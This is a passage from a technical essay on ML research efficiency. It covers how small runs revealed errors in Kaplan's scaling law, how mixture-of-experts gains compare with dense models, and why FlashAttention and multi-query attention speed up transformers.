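The 14x gain applies to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and few are known to have done so. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe used for many models is unclear. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, however, the version of the rule in the table would have given about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Several later models were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size.

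Putting the real models into the loss formula gives gains far below 14x. Gopher used about 4 times as much compute as it would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and data, or 2 times with the refitted constants. For GPT-3 the figures are about 3 and 1.6. These savings are still valuable on such expensive runs.

Kaplan's rule is open to interpretation. At 10^21 FLOP, the version used by Gundlach and colleagues gives a model of 7.7 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues read Kaplan's recommendation as 4.68 billion. Kaplan and colleagues defined the rule in terms of the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which is half the actual compute at the batch size they recommended. Halving the budget before applying the rule accounts for almost all of the difference and cuts the gain at Gopher's budget from 14x to about 7x.

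### Finding the error with small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely fallen when they measured the loss of shorter runs. This explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not show that correcting the schedule would change the exponent.

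In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, with compute budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. After reproducing Kaplan's result, they changed the experiment one step at a time on two collections of web text.

| Cumulative change to the experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
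|---|---|---|
| Settings close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reduce the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Their starting point is close to the exponent of 0.88 in Kaplan's raw data. Kaplan and colleagues lowered that exponent to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model reads before each update to its weights.

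The largest change came from counting the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Small models therefore look much smaller than they are and seem to need much less compute than they do, which makes the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

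The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In Kaplan's experiments it always lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was more than many small models should have trained on in total. These models needed extra text to get past the warm-up and larger models did not, so it looked as though the need for text grew slowly with scale. Porian and colleagues point out that this problem is visible in Kaplan's published graph, where the best number of training steps is often close to or below the 3,000 steps of warm-up.

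Batch size caused a similar distortion. Kaplan's standard batch held about 524,000 tokens, so a small model trained on its optimal budget received only a few hundred updates to its weights. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting on small models, then extrapolated the trends to choose values for larger ones. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, made little difference to the exponent.

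The final experiment used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, and the tuning took another 2.04 × 10^20. The total is about ten days of compute on one H100, or roughly 1/300 of Barnett's estimate of the compute used in Hoffmann's research. Porian and colleagues say they could have found similar settings with 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP of tuning. For Chinchilla's compute budget, their corrected rule predicted a best model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size, although that budget was 23,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

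### Even smaller models

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. From the model sizes in Hoffmann's paper, they estimated how the total number of parameters depends on the number without embeddings:

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

A model with 1 million parameters by Kaplan's count has about 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase by Kaplan's count is therefore only about a 180-fold increase in total size. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's loss formula, limited them to Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters as Kaplan did. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though Hoffmann's formula has an exponent of about 0.5.

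They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Trying four learning rates for each model would take about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP in total, or five minutes on one H100. With the same learning rate for every model, the exponent was 0.58, so careful tuning mattered here too.

After completing their analysis, Pearce and Song checked it by training five models, but models that differ only sixfold in size are weak evidence for a law about models 10,000 times larger. They also treat parameter counting as the main cause and everything else as minor, whereas Porian and colleagues found that warm-up and tuning still mattered a great deal after they had corrected the count. They disagree partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the exponent of 0.73, which already included Kaplan's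 correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88.

Both teams also knew the answer they were looking for, and a researcher who knows the exponent should be 0.5 can keep correcting an experiment until it is. Porian and colleagues tuned their small models at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from Chinchilla, although they estimate that this had little effect. But they also had a check that did not depend on knowing the answer. The loss followed a smooth curve that extrapolated well to larger compute budgets only in the fully tuned experiment. A team in 2020 could have treated an irregular trend as a sign that its small models were badly tuned.

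Kaplan and colleagues had the hardware to make all of these corrections, since the new experiments were about the same size as theirs. Large runs helped mainly because flaws in the setup distort their results less. As models grow, the final layer becomes a negligible part of the total, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training, and the exact settings matter less. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore find approximately the right rule without identifying the main reasons the old one was wrong. Finding it with smaller models would have taken more careful analysis and perhaps some luck in noticing which details mattered.

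### How far small runs can be trusted

Besiroglu and colleagues showed that errors were possible even with Hoffmann's large set of runs. Their refit of the formula changed the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the results of Hoffmann's other two methods. With the new constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, instead of the 32 billion in the table. The refit supports equal scaling, as do several replications by others, but it halves the estimated gain at that budget.

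Predicting the loss of a large model is harder than predicting its best size. Porian and colleagues tested their loss forecast by training a model with 8 × 10^19 FLOP, only about three times their previous maximum, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss bends slightly, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones.

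The exponent relating compute to loss also varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for small transformers, in line with Porian's results, but Hoffmann's formula implies about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute at the first exponent and about 90 times as much at the second. The studies used different text and tokenizers, which may explain much of the gap. Either way, a developer cannot rely on an exponent from someone else's small experiments to forecast a large run.

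A formula that fits its data well can still be much less accurate outside the range of that data. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well several formulas predict runs outside the range used to fit them. On one large grid of training runs, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error on the most distant runs was three times its error within the fitted range. A newer formula that borrows from Kaplan's reduced the distant error by only 6 per cent. When the formulas were fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the newer formula's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. A modified version of the Chinchilla formula predicted the distant runs of the full grid better than either, so no formula was best in every test.

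These uncertainties affect decisions about current models, which are usually trained on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024), more than ten times Chinchilla's ratio. Developers accept some wasted training compute because a smaller model takes less compute to run, a benefit that the compute-equivalent gain leaves out. Hoffmann's original constants imply that the best split between parameters and tokens would have reached Llama 3's loss with about 3 per cent less training compute, while the refitted constants imply about 40 per cent less. Both sets of constants come from the same experiments, but training Llama 3 took about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets.

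## Mixture-of-experts models

The approximation C = 6ND assumes that a model uses all of its N parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them, so its developer can add parameters while the compute per token stays almost the same. Researchers call such models sparse and ordinary ones dense. A sparse model's size can be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, which are the ones that process any single token. Only the active parameters count towards N in the formula.

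### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small router:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector, x, by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, p.
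3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights and skips the others.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ p_i(x) E_i(x)

Suppose a layer has four experts and their scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The weights are about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. If k is 1, only the first expert runs, and the layer multiplies its output by 0.64. Training cannot gradually adjust whether an expert runs, because that choice is all-or-nothing, but the weight changes smoothly, which gives training a way to improve the router.

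### Sparse LSTMs in 2017

Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made them work at scale by placing a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. Each expert in the paper's smaller models had about 1 million parameters, and each token used four experts. Going from 4 to 4,096 experts therefore raised the total from about 4 million to over 4 billion parameters with hardly any change in compute per token. On a benchmark of roughly 1 billion words of news, the largest of these models had 24 per cent lower perplexity than dense models with the same compute per token.

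The 4-billion-parameter model that used the least compute also slightly beat the best published LSTM after the same number of passes over the text, with a perplexity of 34.1 against 34.7. Multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and their measured speed gives about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP for the sparse model and 7.4 × 10^18 for the LSTM, a gain of nearly 12x. One H100 could now finish the sparse model's training run in under half an hour. A different team built the LSTM, so the comparison is not tightly controlled.

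The benefit of extra experts depended on the amount of training text. On the 1-billion-word benchmark, they helped little once the MoE layer had more than 1 billion parameters. With 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39 per cent below that of a dense model with the same compute per token. Perplexity rose again at 137 billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues partly attributed the earlier lack of success with such methods to small datasets. Researchers had tested them on at most 600,000 images.

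They also found that routers tend to favour a few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. Without a correction, the busiest of 256 experts received 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. Adding penalties for uneven use cut the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average and perplexity to 35.6. The problem and its remedy both appeared in models that used about as much compute per token as the least compute-intensive model above.

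### Switch Transformers

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, moved the method to the transformer and sent each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought that a router needed at least two to learn from. To balance the load, they added this penalty to the loss:

α × n × Σ f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is its average router weight, and α is a small constant. The sum is lowest when every expert gets an equal share. Each expert also had a fixed capacity, and tokens sent to a full expert skipped the layer.

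The headline result was a sevenfold speed-up. A model with 64 experts took 60,000 training steps to match the performance that T5-Base, a dense model, reached in 450,000. But T5-Base has only 223 million parameters, and a developer with seven times the compute would have trained a larger dense model. Compared with T5-Large, which uses about 3.4 times as much compute per token, the speed-up was 2.5x. Much of the disagreement about MoE models comes from the choice of which dense model to compare them with.

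Fedus and colleagues trained sparse models matched to three sizes of T5. The table shows how much lower each sparse model's loss was than that of the matching T5 model at two points in training.

| Dense and sparse models | Total parameters | Loss advantage, 250,000 steps | Loss advantage, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base and Switch-Base | 0.2 billion and 7 billion | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| T5-Large and Switch-Large | 0.7 billion and 26 billion | 0.154 | 0.173 |
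| T5-XXL and Switch-XXL | 11 billion and 395 billion | 0.061 | 0.087 |

The advantage shrinks down each column, so a reader in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that experts help small models most. (The last row understates the advantage, because T5-XXL trained on easier text and Switch-XXL had 64 experts instead of 128.) But the advantage also grows along every row, so longer training helped sparse models more than dense ones.

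Large models need far more compute than small ones to lower their loss by the same amount, so differences in loss must be converted to compute-equivalent gains before model sizes can be compared. A smooth curve through the three dense models gives a rough conversion. At 100,000 steps, Switch-Base had just matched T5-Large, a gain of 3.4x. The gain for both Switch-Base and Switch-Large was about 4x after 250,000 steps and nearly 5x after 500,000. The compute-equivalent gain therefore did not shrink between these two smaller sizes, and it grew with longer training.

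### The law that predicted a fading advantage

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They compared three methods of routing in models that spanned five orders of magnitude in size, with up to hundreds of experts and hundreds of billions of parameters. Their law relates loss to N, the size of a dense model with the same compute per token, and E, the number of experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, it is

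log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

The coefficients a and b are negative, so more parameters and more experts both reduce the loss. But c is positive, and the terms that contain E add up to (b + c log N) log E, so the bracket moves towards zero as N grows. Extra experts therefore help less in larger models, and once log N reaches −b/c they don't help at all. If the law were right, developers of the largest models would have no reason to use experts.

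Clark and colleagues had made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced and had trained all their models on the same amount of text, regardless of model size. The Switch table suggests that fixing the amount of text particularly disadvantages large sparse models.

Krajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both the size of the experts and the length of training. They split each expert into G smaller ones and let every token use G times as many, which leaves the total parameters and the experts' compute unchanged but allows many more combinations. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 2 of 16 experts, but more than 4 billion ways to choose 8 of 64 experts a quarter the size. With the best G and amount of training text for each compute budget, the sparse models' advantage over dense models grew with compute.

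Krajewski and colleagues reversed the original prediction using smaller models than it was based on, with roughly 0.1 billion to 4 billion total parameters. Clark and colleagues had trained a huge series of models of increasing size. Their law probably described those models accurately, but it applied only to one setup. More compute would not have corrected it unless they had also changed the size of the experts or the amount of training text.

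### Estimates from 2x to 20x

Researchers now mostly agree that the gain exceeds 1x at every practical scale. They disagree about its size and about whether it grows.

| Source | Largest models (total parameters) | Gain over dense models | Trend with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | none trained; five earlier studies | at most 2x | assumed constant |
| Tian and colleagues (2025) | 28 billion | about 7x at 10^22 FLOP | grows |
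| Krajewski and colleagues (2024) | about 4 billion | about 20x at 10^20 FLOP | grows |

Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE models, which they consider hard to implement and measure at small scale because of routing and load balancing. They based their estimate of a 2x gain on studies with mixed results. One, on image models, reported slightly less than 2x, and another implied much less than 2x at equal compute. A third found larger gains but did not match compute properly, and a fourth had noisy results. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that gains from newer ways of increasing the number of experts may depend on scale. Forethought cites the two larger estimates as evidence that a constant 2x is too low.

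Comparisons that give both models the same amount of text are one likely reason for the low figures. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary of the Gundlach study made this point using a set of training runs from January 2025. By the commenter's reading, a model that activates one parameter in 8 has a gain of 3x but needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. At one in 32, the gain is 6x and the model needs six times as many. Starting from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10^21 FLOP would be:

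| Share of parameters active | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 1 in 8 | 1.7 billion | 13 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 in 32 | 1.2 billion | 38 billion | 141 billion |

An experimenter who adds experts to the best dense model, keeping its 2.9 billion active parameters and 58 billion training tokens, stops training the sparse model too early. Only the dense model has the right balance of parameters and text, so the comparison is unfair even though both models use the same compute. The numbers come from one reader's interpretation of graphs, but Switch-Base's gain also rose during training, which suggests the same conclusion.

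Findings of a constant gain and of a growing one could both be correct. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Changing only the constants leaves the gain the same at every scale. The gain could be roughly constant at each level of sparsity, such as 3x at one level and 6x at a sparser one. A developer who makes models sparser as budgets grow would then see the gain rise.

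The two high estimates also conflict with each other. One is 20x at 10^20 FLOP and grows with compute, but the other is 7x at 10^22 FLOP. Part of the difference again comes from which model's budget is held fixed. Krajewski and colleagues fix the sparse model's budget, so by the usual definition their 20x gain applies at a dense budget of 2 × 10^21 FLOP. This narrows the conflict slightly but does not remove it. The studies also used different numbers and sizes of experts, different text and different dense baselines, and a weak baseline would inflate the gain at every scale.

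The 7x estimate has better support. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models, then tested the resulting scaling law on a larger pair. A sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion after both trained on 1 trillion tokens. The sparse run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense one 3.7 × 10^22. Both models trained well past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, so 7x is not an exact compute-optimal comparison. The Switch results, from an older design, show a gain of 4x to 5x at a few times 10^20 FLOP. This fits a gain of about 7x at 10^22 much better than one of 20x at 10^20.

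### What a small laboratory could have seen

Detecting the gain from mixture-of-experts models never took much compute. Shazeer and colleagues saw it with less than 10^18 FLOP, and Switch-Base matched T5-Large after about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or a little over two days on one H100. Fedus and colleagues report that even two experts improve a model that fits on an ordinary GPU.

Memory was a tighter limit than arithmetic. The big 2017 model that used the least compute had 4.3 billion parameters, which took up 17 gigabytes at standard precision, while the study's GPUs had 12 gigabytes each. The sparsest model in the table above has the same problem today. One H100 could perform 10^21 FLOP in about a month, but training 38 billion parameters typically takes some 600 gigabytes for the parameters and optimizer state, about the capacity of eight H100s. A laboratory with one or two chips could have tested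 models with 8 or 16 experts using little compute, but not models with hundreds.

The slope is much harder to measure. Krajewski and colleagues project that their gain of 20x at 10^20 FLOP will pass 40x at about 10^25, so it grows by only 15 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Over a series of experiments from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, the gain would grow by about a third. With the transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, that growth changes the reducible loss by less than 3 per cent, which an error in the learning rate could easily hide. To detect it, a small team would have needed many well-tuned runs, a fitted law, and the idea of varying expert size and training length together. Clark and colleagues had far more compute and still predicted the wrong direction for the trend, so hardware was probably not the main obstacle.

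### From 2 billion to 671 billion parameters

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear record of how it scaled an MoE design from small tests to one of the largest open models of its time. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai et al., 2024) split experts into smaller ones and added a few shared experts that process every token. The first model had 2 billion total parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Training it took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or six days on one H100. It performed about as well as a conventional MoE model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and compute.

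DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter version, which matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with about 40 per cent of the compute, and a 145-billion-parameter version, which was comparable to its dense 67B model with 28.5 per cent. Barnett puts all the experiments in the paper at 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, about 600 times the compute of the first test. Nearly all of that went on confirming the design at larger sizes, so the total is a poor measure of how much compute it took to notice that the design worked.

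DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used the same basic design with 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, around 16,000 times the compute of the 2-billion-parameter test.

V3 also changed the load balancing. A penalty for uneven use pulls the router away from the experts that would predict the text best. DeepSeek's researchers instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects which experts the router picks but not how the layer weights their outputs. After each training step, they lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. They first compared the two methods on models of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Barnett estimates that these experiments took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. For V3, they repeated the comparison at about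 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. DeepSeek had enough compute for these larger tests and evidently thought them worthwhile, even though the change had already worked in small models.

### Problems that small runs missed

Some instability appears early in training. Fedus and colleagues found that a 32-expert Switch-Base failed to train when it stored all its numbers in a compact 16-bit format. Using higher precision only inside the router fixed this with almost no loss of speed. Starting with smaller random weights also made training far more reliable, and 3,500 steps were enough to see the difference. The same settings worked for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

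The stabilizing techniques did not work for Switch-XXL, whose training was sometimes unstable. It had a quarter as many parameters as the 1.6-trillion-parameter model but used about seven times as much compute per sequence. Fedus and colleagues left the problem unsolved. Compute per token evidently mattered more for stability here than the number of parameters, and a small laboratory can't raise compute per token very far.

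Experiments on a single chip also can't measure the time spent on communication between chips. Large MoE models keep their experts on different chips, so every MoE layer has to send tokens across the network and return the results. Fedus and colleagues already saw a slowdown on 32 processor cores, where Switch-Base handled 1,000 examples per second and T5-Base 1,600, although the two nominally use equal compute. In V3, moving tokens between machines would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and overlapped communication with computation. They needed a large cluster to test these measures, but only for short runs.

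A compute-equivalent gain does not count this lost time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticises existing MoE scaling laws for choosing the number and size of experts without regard to how efficiently the hardware can run them. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) models how the division of compute between attention and experts, which earlier laws mostly held fixed, should change with compute and sparsity. If the best division shifts with scale, a ladder that keeps it constant will understate what a large sparse model can do, much as Clark and colleagues did when they held the training text fixed.

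## FlashAttention and multi-query attention

A chip spends time fetching numbers from memory and writing results back, as well as doing arithmetic. FlashAttention, from 2022, and multi-query attention, from 2019, make transformers faster by reducing these memory reads and writes. A researcher can calculate most of the speedup from a model's dimensions and a chip's specifications, without training a large model.

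### Memory traffic in standard attention

Dao, Fu and colleagues developed FlashAttention on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which it reads at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). Each of its 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of much faster memory. The chip can perform about 312 trillion operations per second, or roughly 160 to 210 in the time it takes to move one byte to or from main memory. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number often enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but the softmax does only a few operations per number, so its speed depends almost entirely on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory.

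For a text of n tokens, standard attention computes an n × n matrix of scores and writes it to main memory. It then reads the scores back, turns them into weights with the softmax, writes the weights to main memory, and reads them back to combine the values. Every layer does this for each of its heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.

Dao and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass through attention with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, using 16 heads with 64 numbers per head, on a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

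| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic, moved a ninth of the data and finished 5.7 times sooner.

This result is close to what one would expect from the chip's specifications. Moving standard attention's 40.3 gigabytes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds. The published operation counts look too low for these dimensions, since standard attention's six matrix multiplications add up to about 825 billion operations, but even that many would take only 2.6 milliseconds at full speed. FlashAttention needs a seventh multiplication, which brings its arithmetic to 3.1 milliseconds, and its memory traffic takes 2 to 3. If each method took only as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic, FlashAttention would be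 about 6.5 to 9 times faster. The measured speed-up was slightly below that range.

### The same result in tiles

The softmax seems to need a whole row of scores at once, because each weight depends on the sum over all tokens. FlashAttention avoids this by splitting the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory. For each token it keeps the highest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a running weighted sum of values (O). When a block with scores s and values v arrives, it updates all three:

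m_new = max(m, highest s in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

The output is O / ℓ after the last block. (The original version also divides after every block, which gives the same answer.)

For example, suppose four tokens have scores of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and their values, simplified to single numbers, are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first block holds two tokens and gives m = 2, ℓ = 1.368 and O = 17.36. The second block raises the highest score to 3, so the old sums are multiplied by e^(−1). Adding the new terms gives ℓ = 1.553 and O = 38.38. Dividing O by ℓ gives an output of 24.71, the same as an ordinary softmax over all four scores.

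The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention recalculates them from m and ℓ, which accounts for its extra arithmetic. It never stores the full matrix, so its memory use grows with n instead of n². The table shows one layer of GPT-2 medium processing one text, with two bytes for each score and four for each running statistic.

| | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
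|---|---|---|
| One n × n matrix for all 16 heads | 34 MB | 8.6 GB |
| m and ℓ for all 16 heads | 0.13 MB | 2.1 MB |

A text 16 times as long needs 256 times as much memory for the matrix but only 16 times as much for the statistics. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so keeping one such matrix per layer for the backward pass would take about 0.8 gigabytes at the shorter length. At the longer length it would take about 206 gigabytes, far more than an A100 has.

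Dao and colleagues proved that the tiled calculation returns exactly the same output as standard attention. If every layer produces the same output and the same weight updates, the trained model must also be the same at any size. A programmer can check the code against standard attention on small random matrices in seconds. Barnett makes the general point that researchers do not need large training runs to validate mathematically equivalent methods.

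But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and chips round their results. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses training failures with FlashAttention in low-precision formats. Checking a single step could miss rounding errors that build up over thousands of steps, so a longer run is still sensible.

### What the training runs added

Dao and colleagues trained whole models on eight A100s. GPT-2 medium took 6.9 days to train with FlashAttention, 11.5 days with Nvidia's optimised Megatron software and 21 days with the widely used Hugging Face version. All three reached a perplexity of 14.2 or 14.3. The paper's headline threefold speed-up is relative to the Hugging Face version. BERT-large, an older language model, took 17.4 minutes to train with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with Nvidia's record-setting code.

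Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 18 days on one H100. Most of this must have been used to train models to show that the faster attention was useful in practice, since timing the attention step itself takes milliseconds. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had published a related method five months earlier that also avoids storing the full matrix. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 1.95 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 80 minutes on one H100.

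The savings matter more as texts get longer. By the usual count for a transformer layer, attention's share of the arithmetic depends on n / 6d, where n is the text's length in tokens and d is the model's width. In GPT-2 medium, with a width of 1,024, attention accounts for about 14 per cent of the operations at 1,024 tokens and 73 per cent at 16,384. Its share of the running time can be larger, because the rest of the layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications that use the chip efficiently. Faster attention also made training on longer texts more practical. A small GPT-2 with a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for Megatron with 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity was 17.5 instead of 18.2. None of this depends on the size of the training run, so a researcher can see how the benefit grows by timing one layer at several text lengths.

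FlashAttention performs slightly more operations than standard attention, so measures based on FLOP miss nearly all of its benefit. Dao and colleagues think that counting operations also misled earlier researchers, who invented approximate forms of attention that used fewer operations but often saved no time. On a set of tasks with long inputs, one such approximation, Reformer, ran 1.3 times as fast as a standard transformer and was less accurate, while FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

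Sanderson and colleagues give FlashAttention a formal compute-equivalent gain of 1x and report its speed-up separately. They call it compute-independent because it helps at every size they considered. In their own tests, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes (a 1.3x speed-up) for a model with about 50 million parameters, and from 484 to 320 minutes (1.5x) for one with about 110 million. Because the speed-up grew with model size, FlashAttention would be scale-dependent under Gundlach and colleagues' definition, at least across these two models.

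### A new version for each generation of chips

FlashAttention's speed depends on the chip, and Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their code might not transfer well to other designs. FlashAttention-2 (2023) divided the work more evenly across the processors, but it reached only 35 per cent of the H100's peak speed, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). Well-tuned matrix multiplication on the same chip reaches 80 to 90 per cent.

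Part of the problem was the exponential function in the softmax, which a separate and much slower unit calculates. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With 128 numbers per head, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work. FlashAttention-3 does both at once by computing the softmax for one group of tokens while the matrix units process another, then swapping the groups. In one test this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations per second. With further changes that use the H100's ability to move data while it computes, FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and reached 75 per cent of the chip's peak speed.

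Nvidia's next data-centre chip, the B200, upset this balance. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) starts with the number of clock cycles each unit needs for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys. The B200 column gives the paper's figures, and the H100 column is calculated from the speeds it lists.

| Work on one block | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
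| Exponentials | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |

On the B200, the exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplication. FlashAttention-4 calculates some of them with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which would otherwise be partly idle. It also skips corrections to the running sums when the highest score has barely changed, and corrects for this in the final division. The H100's matrix instructions do not work on the B200, so much of the older code could not be reused. The new version reached 71 per cent of the chip's peak and was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library. The developers' blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, reports that newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of the same techniques and are now about as fast.

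The bottleneck has already moved again. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300, the B200's successor, and *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) cites Nvidia's figures for further increases in the Rubin generation. Programmers also keep finding small improvements on existing chips. Stashuk, Yu and Shah beat FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by an average of 7.3 per cent in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026). Researchers have also begun to use AI agents for such work, as in *AVO* (2026).

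Developers can calculate where the bottleneck is, but they have to find the best settings by trial and error on the chip itself. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), the developers of FlashAttention-3 chose its final block sizes and the number of overlapping stages by measuring real runs. A cheaper chip from the same generation is a poor substitute. *MpFA* (2026) explains that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card, feeds data to its matrix units differently from the data-centre chips, so code written for the 5090 cannot take full advantage of those chips. Simulation may eventually help. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) roughly reproduced FlashAttention-4's published speeds without access to a B200, though it calls this a coarse and preliminary check. For now, a small team can improve an attention program with very little compute, but only if it has access to the right chip.

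### Multi-query attention

Dao and colleagues designed FlashAttention for training. When a transformer generates text, it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce each new one. The KV cache holds these in memory, and the chip must read the whole cache for every new token.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, proposed that all heads in a layer should share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, supported the idea with an estimate of how many memory accesses generation needs per arithmetic operation. For n tokens, width d, h heads and b texts at once, and leaving out constant factors, the ratios are:

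ordinary attention: n/d + 1/b

multi-query attention: 1/d + n/(d × h) + 1/b

With eight heads and n, d and b all equal to 1,024, the ratio falls from about 1 to 0.13. The n/d term, which comes from rereading the cache, is divided by the number of heads.

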